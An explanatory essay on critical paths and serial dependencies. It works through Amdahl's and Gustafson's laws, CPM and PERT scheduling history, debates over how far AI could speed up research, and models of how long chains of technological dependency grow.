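# Serial dependencies and critical paths in the development of technologies

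## What is a critical path, and why does it limit how fast work can be done?

Two tasks have a serial dependency when the second cannot start until the first is finished. For example, an engineer cannot test an engine before someone has built it. In a large project, many such dependencies form chains of tasks that must be done in order. The chain that takes longest is called the critical path, and the project cannot be finished in less time than that chain takes, however many people work on it.

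Planners of factories and missiles worked out this limit in the 1950s, and it now bears on how far very capable AI could speed up technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeats the definition, and Fortune (2026) reported the essay's forecast that such systems might arrive within one to two years. Would millions of capable researchers advance technology millions of times faster, or would most of them sit waiting for steps that must follow one another?

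Amodei writes that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence, with each depending on the results of the last. But he also writes that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

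The question extends as far as technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physical law allows. A mature civilization could still build more of what it knows how to build, but it would have little left to invent.

### A project of five steps

A dependency graph is a diagram of steps in which an arrow from A to B means that B cannot start until A has finished. The graph contains no loops, because a step that had to wait for its own result could never begin. In a hypothetical project with five steps, each step occupies one worker, and adding a second worker to a step does not make it finish sooner.

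| Step | Duration (months) | Must wait for | Spare time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | nothing | 3 |
| B | 5 | nothing | 1 |
| C | 4 | A and B | 1 |
| D | 10 | nothing | 0 |
| E | 6 | C and D | 0 |

The work in a project is the total time its steps would take one worker, which here is 28 months. Two workers need 18 months. One spends the first ten months on D while the other does B, A and C, which takes until the end of month 12. Neither can begin E before then.

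With unlimited workers, the project takes 16 months. A, B and D all start on the first day. C starts when B ends, after month 5, and finishes after month 9. E cannot start until D ends a month later, and then takes six months. This schedule needs only three workers, and any additional workers would have nothing to do.

The critical path in this project is D followed by E. The other chains are shorter, which is why the table shows spare time for A, B and C. A, C and E take 13 months together, and B, C and E take 15. A could start three months late without delaying the end of the project, and B and C share one spare month. Any delay to D or E delays the whole project by the same amount.

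Suppose someone finds a way to do D in five months, five fewer than before. The project finishes only one month sooner, after 15 months, because E still has to wait for C, which ends after month 9. The critical path is now B, C and E, so shortening D further would not make the project finish any sooner. Halving E instead would have saved the full three months, because every chain runs through E.

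The depth of a dependency graph is the number of steps in the chain with the most steps. Here the depth is three, because A, C and E follow one another, as do B, C and E. The original critical path, D then E, has only two steps, so the chain with the most steps is not always the slowest. D and E are slow because of their step time, which is how long a step takes from start to usable result, however many people work on it.

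Two simple limits hold for any project of this kind. A team of N workers cannot finish in less time than the work divided by N, and it cannot finish in less time than the critical path. There is also a guarantee in the other direction, which computer scientists know as Brent's law. If no worker stands idle while a step is ready to start, the project takes at most

critical path + (work − critical path) / N.

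For two workers on the five-step project, the formula gives 16 + 12/2, or 22 months, and the schedule above is somewhat shorter. A research programme with 1,000 worker-years of work and a critical path of ten years would take a thousand workers at most eleven years, and a million workers at most ten years and nine hours. The first thousand workers therefore save nearly all the time that can be saved, and adding the other 999,000 saves less than a year.

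More workers can still produce more results. A million workers could run many five-step projects at once and finish them all in 16 months, but none would finish sooner. This is why Amodei's two observations are compatible. Adding researchers can multiply independent discoveries while hardly speeding up the last discovery in a long chain.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers express the same limit as a formula for speedup, which is the time one worker would need divided by the time N workers need. The formula rests on the serial fraction, s: the share of a job's original duration that nobody can divide among workers. If the job takes one worker a time T, the serial part takes sT regardless of the size of the team, and the rest takes (1 − s)T/N. Dividing T by the sum of the two gives Amdahl's law:

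S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/s. With a serial fraction of 5%, 100 workers give a speedup of 16.8, and no number of workers gives more than 20.

| Workers | Speedup at s = 1% | Speedup at s = 5% | Speedup at s = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 4.0 |
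| No limit | 100 | 20 | 4 |

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, the designer of IBM's System/360 computers, who argued at a 1967 conference against relying on machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed were for managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third of its original size was highly improbable. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. The formula gives similar limits of 5 for a serial fraction of 20% and 7.5 for one of 13.3%.

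The paper has no equations, so the formula does not appear in it. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a Personal Tribute* (2015), Amdahl showed the formula on slides in a debate with Daniel Slotnick, who argued for the ILLIAC IV, a computer whose first version had 64 processors. Amdahl estimated that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of the machine's cycles, so 64 processors would deliver only a twofold to fourfold speedup. Three years later, Willis Ware printed the formula in a report for the RAND research institute and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl gave his own account of the original formula much later, in a retrospective (Amdahl, 2013).

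Amdahl concluded in 1967 that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by very nearly as much. This is a narrower claim than the general opposition to parallel computing that Amdahl's law has led people to attribute to him, which HPCwire calls a myth.

Amdahl's law gives the same maximum speedup as the critical path if the critical path's share of the total work is used as the serial fraction. In the five-step project, the critical path is 16 of the 28 months of work, or 57%, so the maximum speedup is 28/16, or 1.75. With two workers, however, Amdahl's law gives 22 months, while the real schedule takes 18. This is because the formula is based on everyone else being idle during the serial part, whereas in the project A, B and C go forward while D is still running. Using a single serial fraction can therefore underestimate how much a small team speeds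 up the work, though it gives the correct limit. The formula also applies to a job of fixed size, and it is debatable whether research is such a job.

### How planners met the same limit

The critical path method began at the chemical company DuPont, which in December 1956 assigned the engineer Morgan Walker to improve its construction scheduling. Walker took the problem to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, recall that they first called the slowest sequence of jobs the "main chain". The better name, "critical path", came from a US Navy team that had independently developed a similar method.

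Kelley and Walker's first paper on the method, *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), defined a job as critical if the time available for it equals the time it takes, and called jobs with time to spare "floaters". In a trial on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, divided into 393 jobs, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Their calculations showed that by expediting only the critical jobs, the builders could finish two months earlier at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for about 1% more in direct costs. DuPont did not run the project on this schedule, so the four months were a prediction. But in a test at DuPont's Louisville works, which had to shut down for maintenance many times a year, the method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis of which jobs had to wait for which.

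Kelley and Walker also gave each job a minimum duration, which they called its crash duration. A manager can speed up a job by adding people or having them work longer weeks, but only up to a point. For example, ten workers may be available for a site that has room for only five. In software, adding people to a late project can make it even later, which is known as Brooks's law. Sometimes a different method can reduce the minimum duration when more labour cannot. Builders can, for instance, pour quick-setting concrete instead of waiting for ordinary concrete to set.

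When an engineer from Boeing asked what happens to the critical path as managers compress a schedule, Walker answered that they will add more critical paths. This happens in the five-step project once D is down to nine months. The chain through D and the chain through B and C then both take 15 months, so a planner has to shorten both to finish sooner, unless E can go faster. Each further month saved therefore tends to cost more than the one before.

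The Navy's method, PERT, is closer to research because the Navy built it for a development programme, the Polaris submarine-launched missile. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) estimated that the plan might need more than 5,000 events, each marking the start or end of a task. The planners acknowledged that they were trying to schedule "intellectual activity", with little past experience to go on and unpredictable results, so they asked engineers for three estimates of each task's duration: optimistic (a), most likely (m) and pessimistic (b). They calculated the expected duration as (a + 4m + b)/6, so estimates of 4, 6 and 14 months give an expected duration of 7 months. They then added up the expected durations along each chain to find the critical path, and warned that a slip anywhere on it would delay the end of the programme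 by a similar amount.

Kelley and Walker objected that this procedure makes every date too early. Suppose that two steps each independently take either 8 or 12 months with equal odds, and that a third step needs both results. Each of the first two takes 10 months on average, so PERT schedules the third to begin after month 10. But the third can begin after month 8 only if both steps take 8 months, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it begins after month 12, so the average wait is 11 months. If the third step needed ten such results, it would almost always have to wait the full 12. When step times are uncertain, as they are in research, a critical path computed from averages understates how long the project will take, and the error grows with the number of results a step must wait for.

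### The number of steps and the time per step

The length of a critical path is the number of steps on it multiplied by their average duration. Once there are enough workers to work on every step whose prerequisites are complete, adding more changes neither the number of steps nor their average duration. Shortening the path then requires removing steps or making the remaining ones faster.

Faster thinking shortens a step only to the extent that thinking takes up the time. Suppose a step consists of one month of design followed by eleven months of growing plants in a field. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster would still need about eleven months. If the design took eleven months and the growing took one, the same researcher would need little more than one month. Removing a step saves all of its time, including any spent waiting, but it requires a way to do without the step's result.

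The number of steps between present technology and maturity would not by itself give a date, because the date also depends on how long each step takes. Thirty consecutive steps of two years each take 60 years, while a thousand consecutive steps of a day each take less than three years.

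## Does Amdahl's law describe research?

People who apply Amdahl's law to research use it to make two different claims. One is that AI will leave some research tasks as slow as before. The other is that some tasks must wait for the results of others. In computers, the data management that worried Amdahl was both hard to speed up and sequential, but a research task can have either property without the other.

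### Slow tasks and waiting tasks

Suppose two projects would each take one person twelve months. The first is twelve month-long field surveys. No survey needs the results of another, but thinking faster would not make a surveyor walk faster. The second is twelve month-long mathematical derivations, each of which starts from the result of the one before.

| Project | One worker | Twelve workers | One worker who thinks 100 times faster |
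|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent surveys | 12 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| Twelve derivations in sequence | 12 months | 12 months | less than 4 days |

Hiring more surveyors speeds up the surveys, but faster thinking does not. The researcher's serial speed determines how long the derivations take, so hiring more people does not shorten them. Many real steps are slow for both reasons. For example, a clinical trial cannot start until there is a drug to test, and it then takes years because patients respond at their own pace.

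Amdahl's formula covers the first claim if s is the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up and N is the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this to systems such as Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which can do in hours the reading and hypothesis-making that take a team weeks or months. If that work takes 5% of a project's time, doing it 100 times faster saves slightly less than 5%.

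The formula does not include the order of tasks. It adds up their durations as if one worker did everything, so it limits how much labour can be saved. It also limits calendar time, but only when nobody can add people to the slow tasks, as with the derivations, or when nobody adds them.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up in stages. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" makes research 5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, a "superhuman AI researcher" 25 times, and a "superintelligent AI researcher" 250 times. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes these multipliers. Building a leading AI model involves many activities besides inventing better algorithms, including gathering data, running large computing systems and testing for safety. The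 post predicts that AI will be of little help with some of them for a long time.

In the discussion below the post, the author gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research comprises 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little or no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so even if everything else took no time, research could go at most 100 times as fast, well short of 250.

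One commenter thought that Amdahl's law could just as well favour AI. Suppose that 199 activities take people a year each and one takes them 100 years. An AI half as good as people at some of the 199, but 100 times better at the slow one, would finish in two years instead of 100. This calculation assumes that all 200 activities run side by side, so the longest determines how long the project takes. The post's author was instead adding the times together, which gives 299 years of work for people and 399 for an AI that needs two years for each of the 199. The two drew opposite conclusions from the same law because the commenter was reasoning about a critical path and the author about a total. The author replied that human AI research does not in fact depend on any single serial activity.

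Another reply changed the author's mind. It relied on the scenario's definition of a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. If such a system is only as good as people at the ten awkward activities and works 30 times as fast, those activities take less time too, and the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. The author objected that fast AIs may be worth very little if their output is bad, for example if they choose poor experiments, but AIs with that weakness would not meet the definition. The follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdrew the claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone and suggested instead that the milestones themselves might take longer to reach.

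That doesn't fully settle the question, because a system that does every part of a researcher's job still has to wait for its experiments. The commenter who won the argument agreed that very large multipliers would depend on having enough computing power to run the experiments.

### Can fast work replace slow work?

The 1% in the author's example is a share of research as people do it now. Suppose a programme consists of 900 days of thinking and 100 one-day experiments, all in sequence. The experiments take 10% of the time, so Amdahl's law appears to limit the speedup to 10. But if thinking takes almost no time, the researchers can analyse each result far more thoroughly before choosing the next experiment. If they then need only 20 experiments, the programme takes about 20 days and the speedup is about 50. The formula is still correct, but the limit of 10 assumed that the programme would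 still need all 100 experiments.

The post accepts that excellent choices of experiment could make up for slow work elsewhere. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, another essay on the scenario, describes how this might happen in AI research, where the cost of training models limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. Some researchers are known for good "research taste", meaning that the experiments they choose succeed more often, and an AI might in principle have better taste than any of them. It could also waste fewer experiments through mistakes. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. If the laboratory in the example could have run all 100 experiments on the same day, needing only 20 would save equipment but no time.

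Another commenter argued that the present mix of tasks is a choice. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal, but people built aircraft by ignoring every method that took a million years. Before then, an observer who knew only evolution might have concluded that some parts of the process must always be slow. A fast-thinking AI might similarly ignore any method that needs months of experiments and look for one that works with very small models trained very quickly. The post's author replied that this assumes an AI already good enough to plan around its own weaknesses, whereas the question was how long it would take to get one.

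Both replies are strongest when the slow task is only a means of getting information that might come from elsewhere, and weaker when the outcome of the task itself is what people want to know. For example, a company that must show that a drug is safe after five years of use can avoid the five-year wait only if it has a prediction that doctors and regulators have reason to trust.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

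Amdahl had assumed a job of fixed size. In the 1988 article *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems, such as a more detailed simulation, and run them in about the same time as before. He also found that the serial part of a program typically does not grow with the size of the problem.

Let s′ be the share of its running time that a machine with N processors spends on the serial part. A single processor would take s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long over the same enlarged job, so Gustafson's speedup is

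S = s′ + (1 − s′)N.

With 1,000 processors and s′ = 5%, this gives 950, where Amdahl's formula gave 19.6. The two results are compatible because Amdahl's 5% is a share of the running time on one processor, while s′ is a share of the running time on all 1,000. On a single processor, the enlarged job would spend only about 0.005% of its time on the serial part, and with that fraction Amdahl's formula also gives 950.

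Suppose a search for a drug begins with a year of preparation that researchers cannot divide among themselves, followed by 19 person-years of screening 19,000 compounds. One researcher needs twenty years, and a thousand need a year and a week. If the thousand work for two years instead, they can screen a million compounds, more than fifty times as many, and may well find a better drug. Gustafson described this kind of gain. But finding the best of the original 19,000 compounds still takes at least a year, however many researchers there are.

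Gustafson's law does not shorten the serial part of developing one fixed technology. A larger search makes that technology arrive sooner only if it finds something that removes the need for a later step. Larger problems can also bring diminishing returns. If a calculation's work grows with the cube of its size, doubling the processors allows a problem only 26% larger in the same time.

### Jones's model of AI in research

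In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, quantifies how far fast work can replace slow work. Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In this model, the effect of better AI on the rate of progress depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks, θ (theta).

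If r is the amount of a task that gets done, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

This is a kind of average in which the smallest values count most, and increasingly so as θ falls. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the result at θ = −1, where the formula is the harmonic mean, never exceeds 2. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which would grow without limit. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the value of the worst task, which stays at 1.

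A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. Let m be the share of the budget that it spends on machines at the start. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(1 − m + m·λ^(−b))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Jones mostly sets m at one third, because labour accounts for about two thirds of spending on research and development. The formula then gives these results:

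| Strength of bottlenecks | Machines 100 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| θ → −∞ (strongest) | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| θ = −1 (strong) | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| θ = −1/2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| θ = −0.1 (weak) | 3.8 | 86 |

In the strong case, b is 1/2 and the limit is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, so even infinitely productive machines would make progress little more than twice as fast. In the weak case, b is 1/11 and the limit is (2/3)^(−11), or about 86, but making the machines a hundred times as productive would still speed up progress less than fourfold.

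The limit of 2.25 is the product of two factors of 1.5. If the laboratory kept its budget divided as before, instant machine work would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, which is Amdahl's limit when a third of the work takes no time. Because the machine tasks now cost nothing, the laboratory can also move that third of its budget to people, who then get 1.5 times as much done. Jones identifies Amdahl's law with θ = −1, which is correct if the division of the budget is fixed. If the laboratory can reallocate the money, the formula matches Amdahl's only in the table's first row.

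AI can also take over tasks that people do now, and this matters more. If people keep a share h of their present tasks and AI is infinitely productive at everything else, the gain is (h(1 − m))^(−1/b). At θ = −1, automating a quarter of human tasks allows at most a fourfold gain, while automating 90% allows at most a 225-fold gain. At θ = −1/2, these limits are 8 and 3,375. Jones calls AI transformative in a field if it makes progress there ten times as fast. With θ = −1, that requires AI to take over about half of what human researchers do, however well it does the tasks it already has. All these gains are initial, and they shrink later if each advance makes the next one harder.

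The best evidence on θ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields. They found θ below zero in all of them, and about −1 in the median field. But they inferred this from differences among the people on a team, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. Jones adds an example from economics. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. Economists have had decades to adapt to computers, so this counts against the idea that researchers will easily rearrange their work around whatever tasks become faster.

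The model accounts for slow tasks but not for waiting. Its tasks have no order, and doubling the number of people on a task always doubles how much of it gets done. If the remaining human tasks were steps in a chain, like the twelve derivations, moving money to them would achieve nothing, and the limit in the strong case would fall from 2.25 back to 1.5. The economist Philip Trammell has studied growth when only a limited amount of research can usefully be done at once.

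### Evidence that testing has become the bottleneck

If AI speeds up the early stages of research more than the late ones, unfinished work should pile up before the late stages. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a backlog in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists thought that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, a speedup of about 1.2 for someone who works 45 hours.

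In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the previous two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved verifying the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

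A growing backlog is to be expected. If a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests ten, it has no queue. If AI doubles the number of ideas and the laboratory still tests ten, the queue grows by ten a month. The laboratory gets no more results than before, though they may be better if it can tell which ten hypotheses are most worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he and his colleagues did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, but that he suspects many are worth considering.

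The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and because the researchers recruited through online panels, it may include too many frequent users of AI. It is also better evidence that some tasks are slow than that they have to wait for other tasks. More laboratories could clear a backlog of hypotheses that do not depend on one another, just as more surveyors could finish the twelve surveys sooner. To show that the critical path was limiting research, the researchers would have had to ask scientists whether they were waiting for one result before they could choose the next experiment.

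Other recent work finds that AI helps unevenly. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

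The position of the bottleneck therefore differs between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can propose and test ideas entirely on a computer, although they still need computing power and good data. Nearly a quarter of all scientists surveyed said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

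## Why do technologies depend on earlier ones, and how long are the chains?

DuPont's planners could find out which jobs had to wait for others by asking the people who did them, but nobody can draw up such a list for technology as a whole. Historians can show that one invention came before another, and often that the later inventor knew of the earlier one, but this doesn't prove that the later invention had to wait. A dependency graph should have an arrow from A to B only if B was impossible without A, so it matters what B needed A for.

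### What one technology needs from another

Most obviously, a technology depends on earlier ones for its components. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives early radio as an example. In 1912, engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a steady wave, and the two together helped make possible the mixer, which shifts a signal to another frequency. Radio transmitters and receivers followed, and then broadcasting. A given design cannot work until its components exist, but other designs can use different components. Later radios, for example, used transistors instead of triodes.

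An earlier technology may instead be a tool for making the later one. In 2004, physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by using adhesive tape to peel it off a block of graphite. In an essay for Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois traces that tape back through cellophane and artificial silk to the silk of ancient China. A dependency on a tool is strict only if no other tool could do the same job. Tape was the first way to get graphene, but manufacturers can now grow it from a gas without tape.

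A third need is for knowledge. In the 1850s the Geissler tube, a gas-filled glass tube that lit up in colours, was a curiosity. It led to the discovery of cathode rays, which turned out to be streams of electrons, and in 1904 to the vacuum-tube diode, from which the electronics industry grew. An inventor who needs a fact cannot proceed until somebody has discovered it, though the discovery might have come by another route. People can also use an effect without understanding it, as glassmakers did for centuries when they followed recipes they could not explain.

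Patents offer some evidence that fields depend on one another's knowledge. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, sorted nearly ten million US patents from 1836 to 2017 into about 650 fields and counted how often each field cited the others. Fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast too. The pattern vanished when they rewired the citations at random, and using the real citations improved their forecasts of patenting by 20% on average. This doesn't show that any particular invention required an earlier one, since a surge in demand could make two neighbouring fields grow together. Two fields can also depend on each other, although two inventions cannot. For example, better chips make better design software possible, and engineers then use that software to design the next chips.

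Sometimes an earlier technology matters because it gave somebody a reason to pay for an intermediate device. Radar needs amplifiers and wave generators, which engineers had already developed for radio. Arthur suggests in *An Experiment in Evolution* that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. This dependency is not strict, because a government that foresaw radar could have paid for the amplifiers. But if nobody foresees the final device, the lack of an earlier use can delay it as long as a missing part would.

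Finally, an inventor may simply have borrowed an idea. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen photographed Venus crossing the sun with a "photographic revolver", whose turning mechanism came from Samuel Colt's revolver. Janssen's device inspired the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey to build a photographic gun, which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera of 1891. Colt's revolver descended from the revolving guns of the 1500s, the multi-barrelled guns of the 1330s, earlier cannons and Chinese gunpowder. This chain of eight inventions spans about a thousand years. But a film camera needs a lens, light-sensitive film and a way of moving the film, and people could have devised all three without guns.

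A historical chain of events can therefore be much longer than the chain of steps that had to happen in order. To find out which earlier steps were necessary, we would have to rerun history without some of them, as Arthur and Polak did in a simulated world.

### Invention by random combination

W. Brian Arthur, an economist, and Wolfgang Polak, a computer scientist, investigated whether complicated technologies could arise purely by combining simpler ones. They worked with logic circuits, which take in one pattern of ones and zeros and produce another. A computer can calculate exactly what any combination of circuits does, but could not easily evaluate a combination of, say, papermaking and fertiliser chemistry.

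Each run began with one device, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Arthur and Polak also gave the program a fixed list of needs, or useful functions, such as comparing or adding two numbers. At each step the program picked up to twelve existing circuits at random, wired them together at random and tested the results. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or that did the same job at lower cost. Every circuit it kept became a building block for later combinations.

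Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, the program had invented circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers (numbers with four binary digits) or check whether they were equal, although no single run necessarily produced all of these circuits. Progress came in bursts. Once a run had found a circuit for the function OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed.

Arthur and Polak then replaced the full list of needs with a short list of functions useful for addition. With the full list, some runs had taken more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder, but with the short list, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. The short list included the full adder, a circuit that handles one column of a sum by adding two digits and the carry from the previous column to produce a digit and a new carry. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list,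 the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

The size of the search explains why technologies depend on earlier ones. A circuit with n inputs and m outputs can receive 2^n input patterns and respond to each with any of 2^m output patterns. The number of possible functions is therefore (2^m)^(2^n), which grows doubly exponentially with n.

| Circuit | Inputs | Outputs | Possible functions |
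|---|---|---|---|
| Full adder | 3 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 2-bit adder | 4 | 3 | about 280 trillion |
| 8-bit adder | 16 | 9 | more than 10^177,554 |

Random wiring has a fair chance of finding a full adder, which is one of 65,536 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs. The program can then join two full adders to make a 2-bit adder, or eight to make an 8-bit adder. Without the full adder, it would have to find the 2-bit adder by chance among 280 trillion functions, and the 8-bit adder among about 10^177,554. These counts are only a rough guide, because random wiring produces some functions much more often than others, but no such bias could make up for the number of functions in the 8-bit case.

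The program did not strictly need the full adder. In some runs with the full adder on the list, the 2-bit adder appeared first. This could happen because the program also kept circuits that only partly met a need, and circuits on the way to a full adder were useful for a 2-bit adder too. One such circuit got two of the three output digits of a 2-bit sum right, and a few more parts corrected the third. The program did need some use for half-finished circuits so that it would keep them. Lacking one was like lacking a use that would have paid for the intermediate devices in the radar example.

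The intermediate needs also had to be relevant. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. The program also often failed to reach complicated functions that had no regular pattern. Addition suits this kind of search because every column of a sum works the same way.

The order of invention also varied. In some runs the program invented a circuit for logical implication before the simpler one for NOT, and used it in many later circuits until simpler ones replaced it. Arthur compares this to people discovering bronze before iron and making many things of bronze that they would otherwise have made of iron. A historian who saw only one run might record that dozens of technologies depended on implication, even though another run built the same technologies from other parts.

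An engineer who understands addition could build an 8-bit adder without any of this history. Every column follows the same rule, so she could build a circuit for that rule from nine NAND gates, repeat it eight times and connect each carry to the next column. This takes 72 gates and doesn't require a 2-bit adder as an intermediate goal. Every circuit in the experiment can be made from NAND gates alone, so the 8-bit adder strictly requires only the NAND gate, which the program started with. Arthur and Polak point out that designing efficient circuits is an engineering problem that has already been solved, and that they were studying something else.

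The experiment therefore shows how much a blind search depends on intermediate devices. Real inventors search much less blindly, but they can rarely predict results as well as the engineer can. She can use the rules of logic to work out exactly what 72 gates will do before she connects any of them, whereas a chemist designing a new catalyst has no theory that reliable. A designer can skip more intermediate devices if she can better predict, through planning and simulation, how unbuilt devices will behave.

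### A map of historical inventions

The most ambitious attempt to graph the dependencies between real technologies is Fortier-Dubois's historical tech tree, an interactive chart that runs from stone tools to robotaxis. The name comes from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players must discover one technology to unlock the next. In his essay for Asterisk, Fortier-Dubois reported that the tree had more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links. Downes (2025), in *Historical Tech Tree*, reports 1,919 technologies and 2,239 links as of July 2025.

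Fortier-Dubois chose the links by hand, working mainly from Wikipedia and turning to scholarly books and articles where its claims seemed doubtful. He linked an invention to an earlier one whenever a source described it as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of the earlier one. A technology generally gets its own place in the tree if it has its own Wikipedia page and gave people a new capability. It is dated to its first practical version. If several people invented something independently, the tree usually shows only the earliest invention.

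The tree's links mean something looser than the arrows in a dependency graph. The project's description, quoted in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, lists "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations, and so on". For example, Colt's revolver is linked to Janssen's camera because the revolver inspired the camera. Anyone looking for a critical path in the tree would first have to remove the links where the later technology could have been developed without the earlier one.

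Many real prerequisites are also missing from the tree. Months after starting, Fortier-Dubois found that he had left out the compass and semiconductors, and he expects that other large omissions remain. Readers have complained that the tree neglects metallurgy, precision machining and basic science. One noticed that the gas turbine had no predecessor in it, though gas turbines require heat-resistant alloys. Another pointed out that the tree had no entries on batteries after 1985.

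The tree has 2,239 links among 1,919 technologies, or fewer than 1.2 recorded predecessors per technology on average, which suggests that many links are missing. Arthur and Polak's mixer had at least two predecessors, the amplifier and the oscillator, and a gas turbine needs a compressor, a combustion chamber, a turbine and the machines to make them. Missing links can only make the longest chain in a graph look too short, while links that record mere inspiration can make it look too long. Nobody seems to have published the length of the tree's longest chain, and both kinds of error would make it hard to interpret.

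### How depth grows with the number of technologies

Without a measured figure, one can ask how long the chains should be under a simple rule for how new technologies choose their predecessors. Suppose that each new technology builds on exactly one earlier technology, picked at random from all that exist. It is then one link deeper than the technology it picked, so its average depth is one more than the average depth of everything before it. Working this out from the first technology onwards gives technology number n an average depth of

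1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n − 1),

which is close to the natural logarithm of n. The average is between 7 and 8 links for technology number 1,550 and between 12 and 13 for number 155,000. Multiplying the number of technologies by a hundred adds fewer than five links to the chain. This is because a random choice from the whole of history goes, on average, halfway back to the beginning, so a few jumps cover the entire distance.

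Now suppose that each new technology builds on one of the latest 100. Each link then goes back about 50 places on average, so the chain behind technology number n has about n/50 links, and its length grows in proportion to n. The chain has 31 links for technology number 1,550 and about 3,100 for number 155,000.

Most technologies need more than one predecessor, which lengthens the chains. *The Longest Path in the Price Model* (Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite, 2020) studies this in a standard model of how scientific papers cite one another, named after the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Each new paper in the model cites several earlier ones, some picked at random and the rest in proportion to how often they have already been cited. The researchers followed the chain that runs from each paper to the most recent one it cites. If a paper makes three random choices, the latest of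 the three is usually not far back, so each link is shorter and the chain has about three times as many links as with one choice. Its length still grows only with the logarithm of the number of papers. In simulations, the longest chain in the model was longer than this one but also grew logarithmically.

| How a new technology chooses its predecessors | Links behind number 1,550 | Links behind number 155,000 |
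|---|---|---|
| One, from all earlier technologies | 7 to 8 | 12 to 13 |
| Three, from all earlier technologies | at least 20 | at least 34 |
| One, from the latest 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
| Three, from the latest 100 | at least 61 | at least 6,100 |

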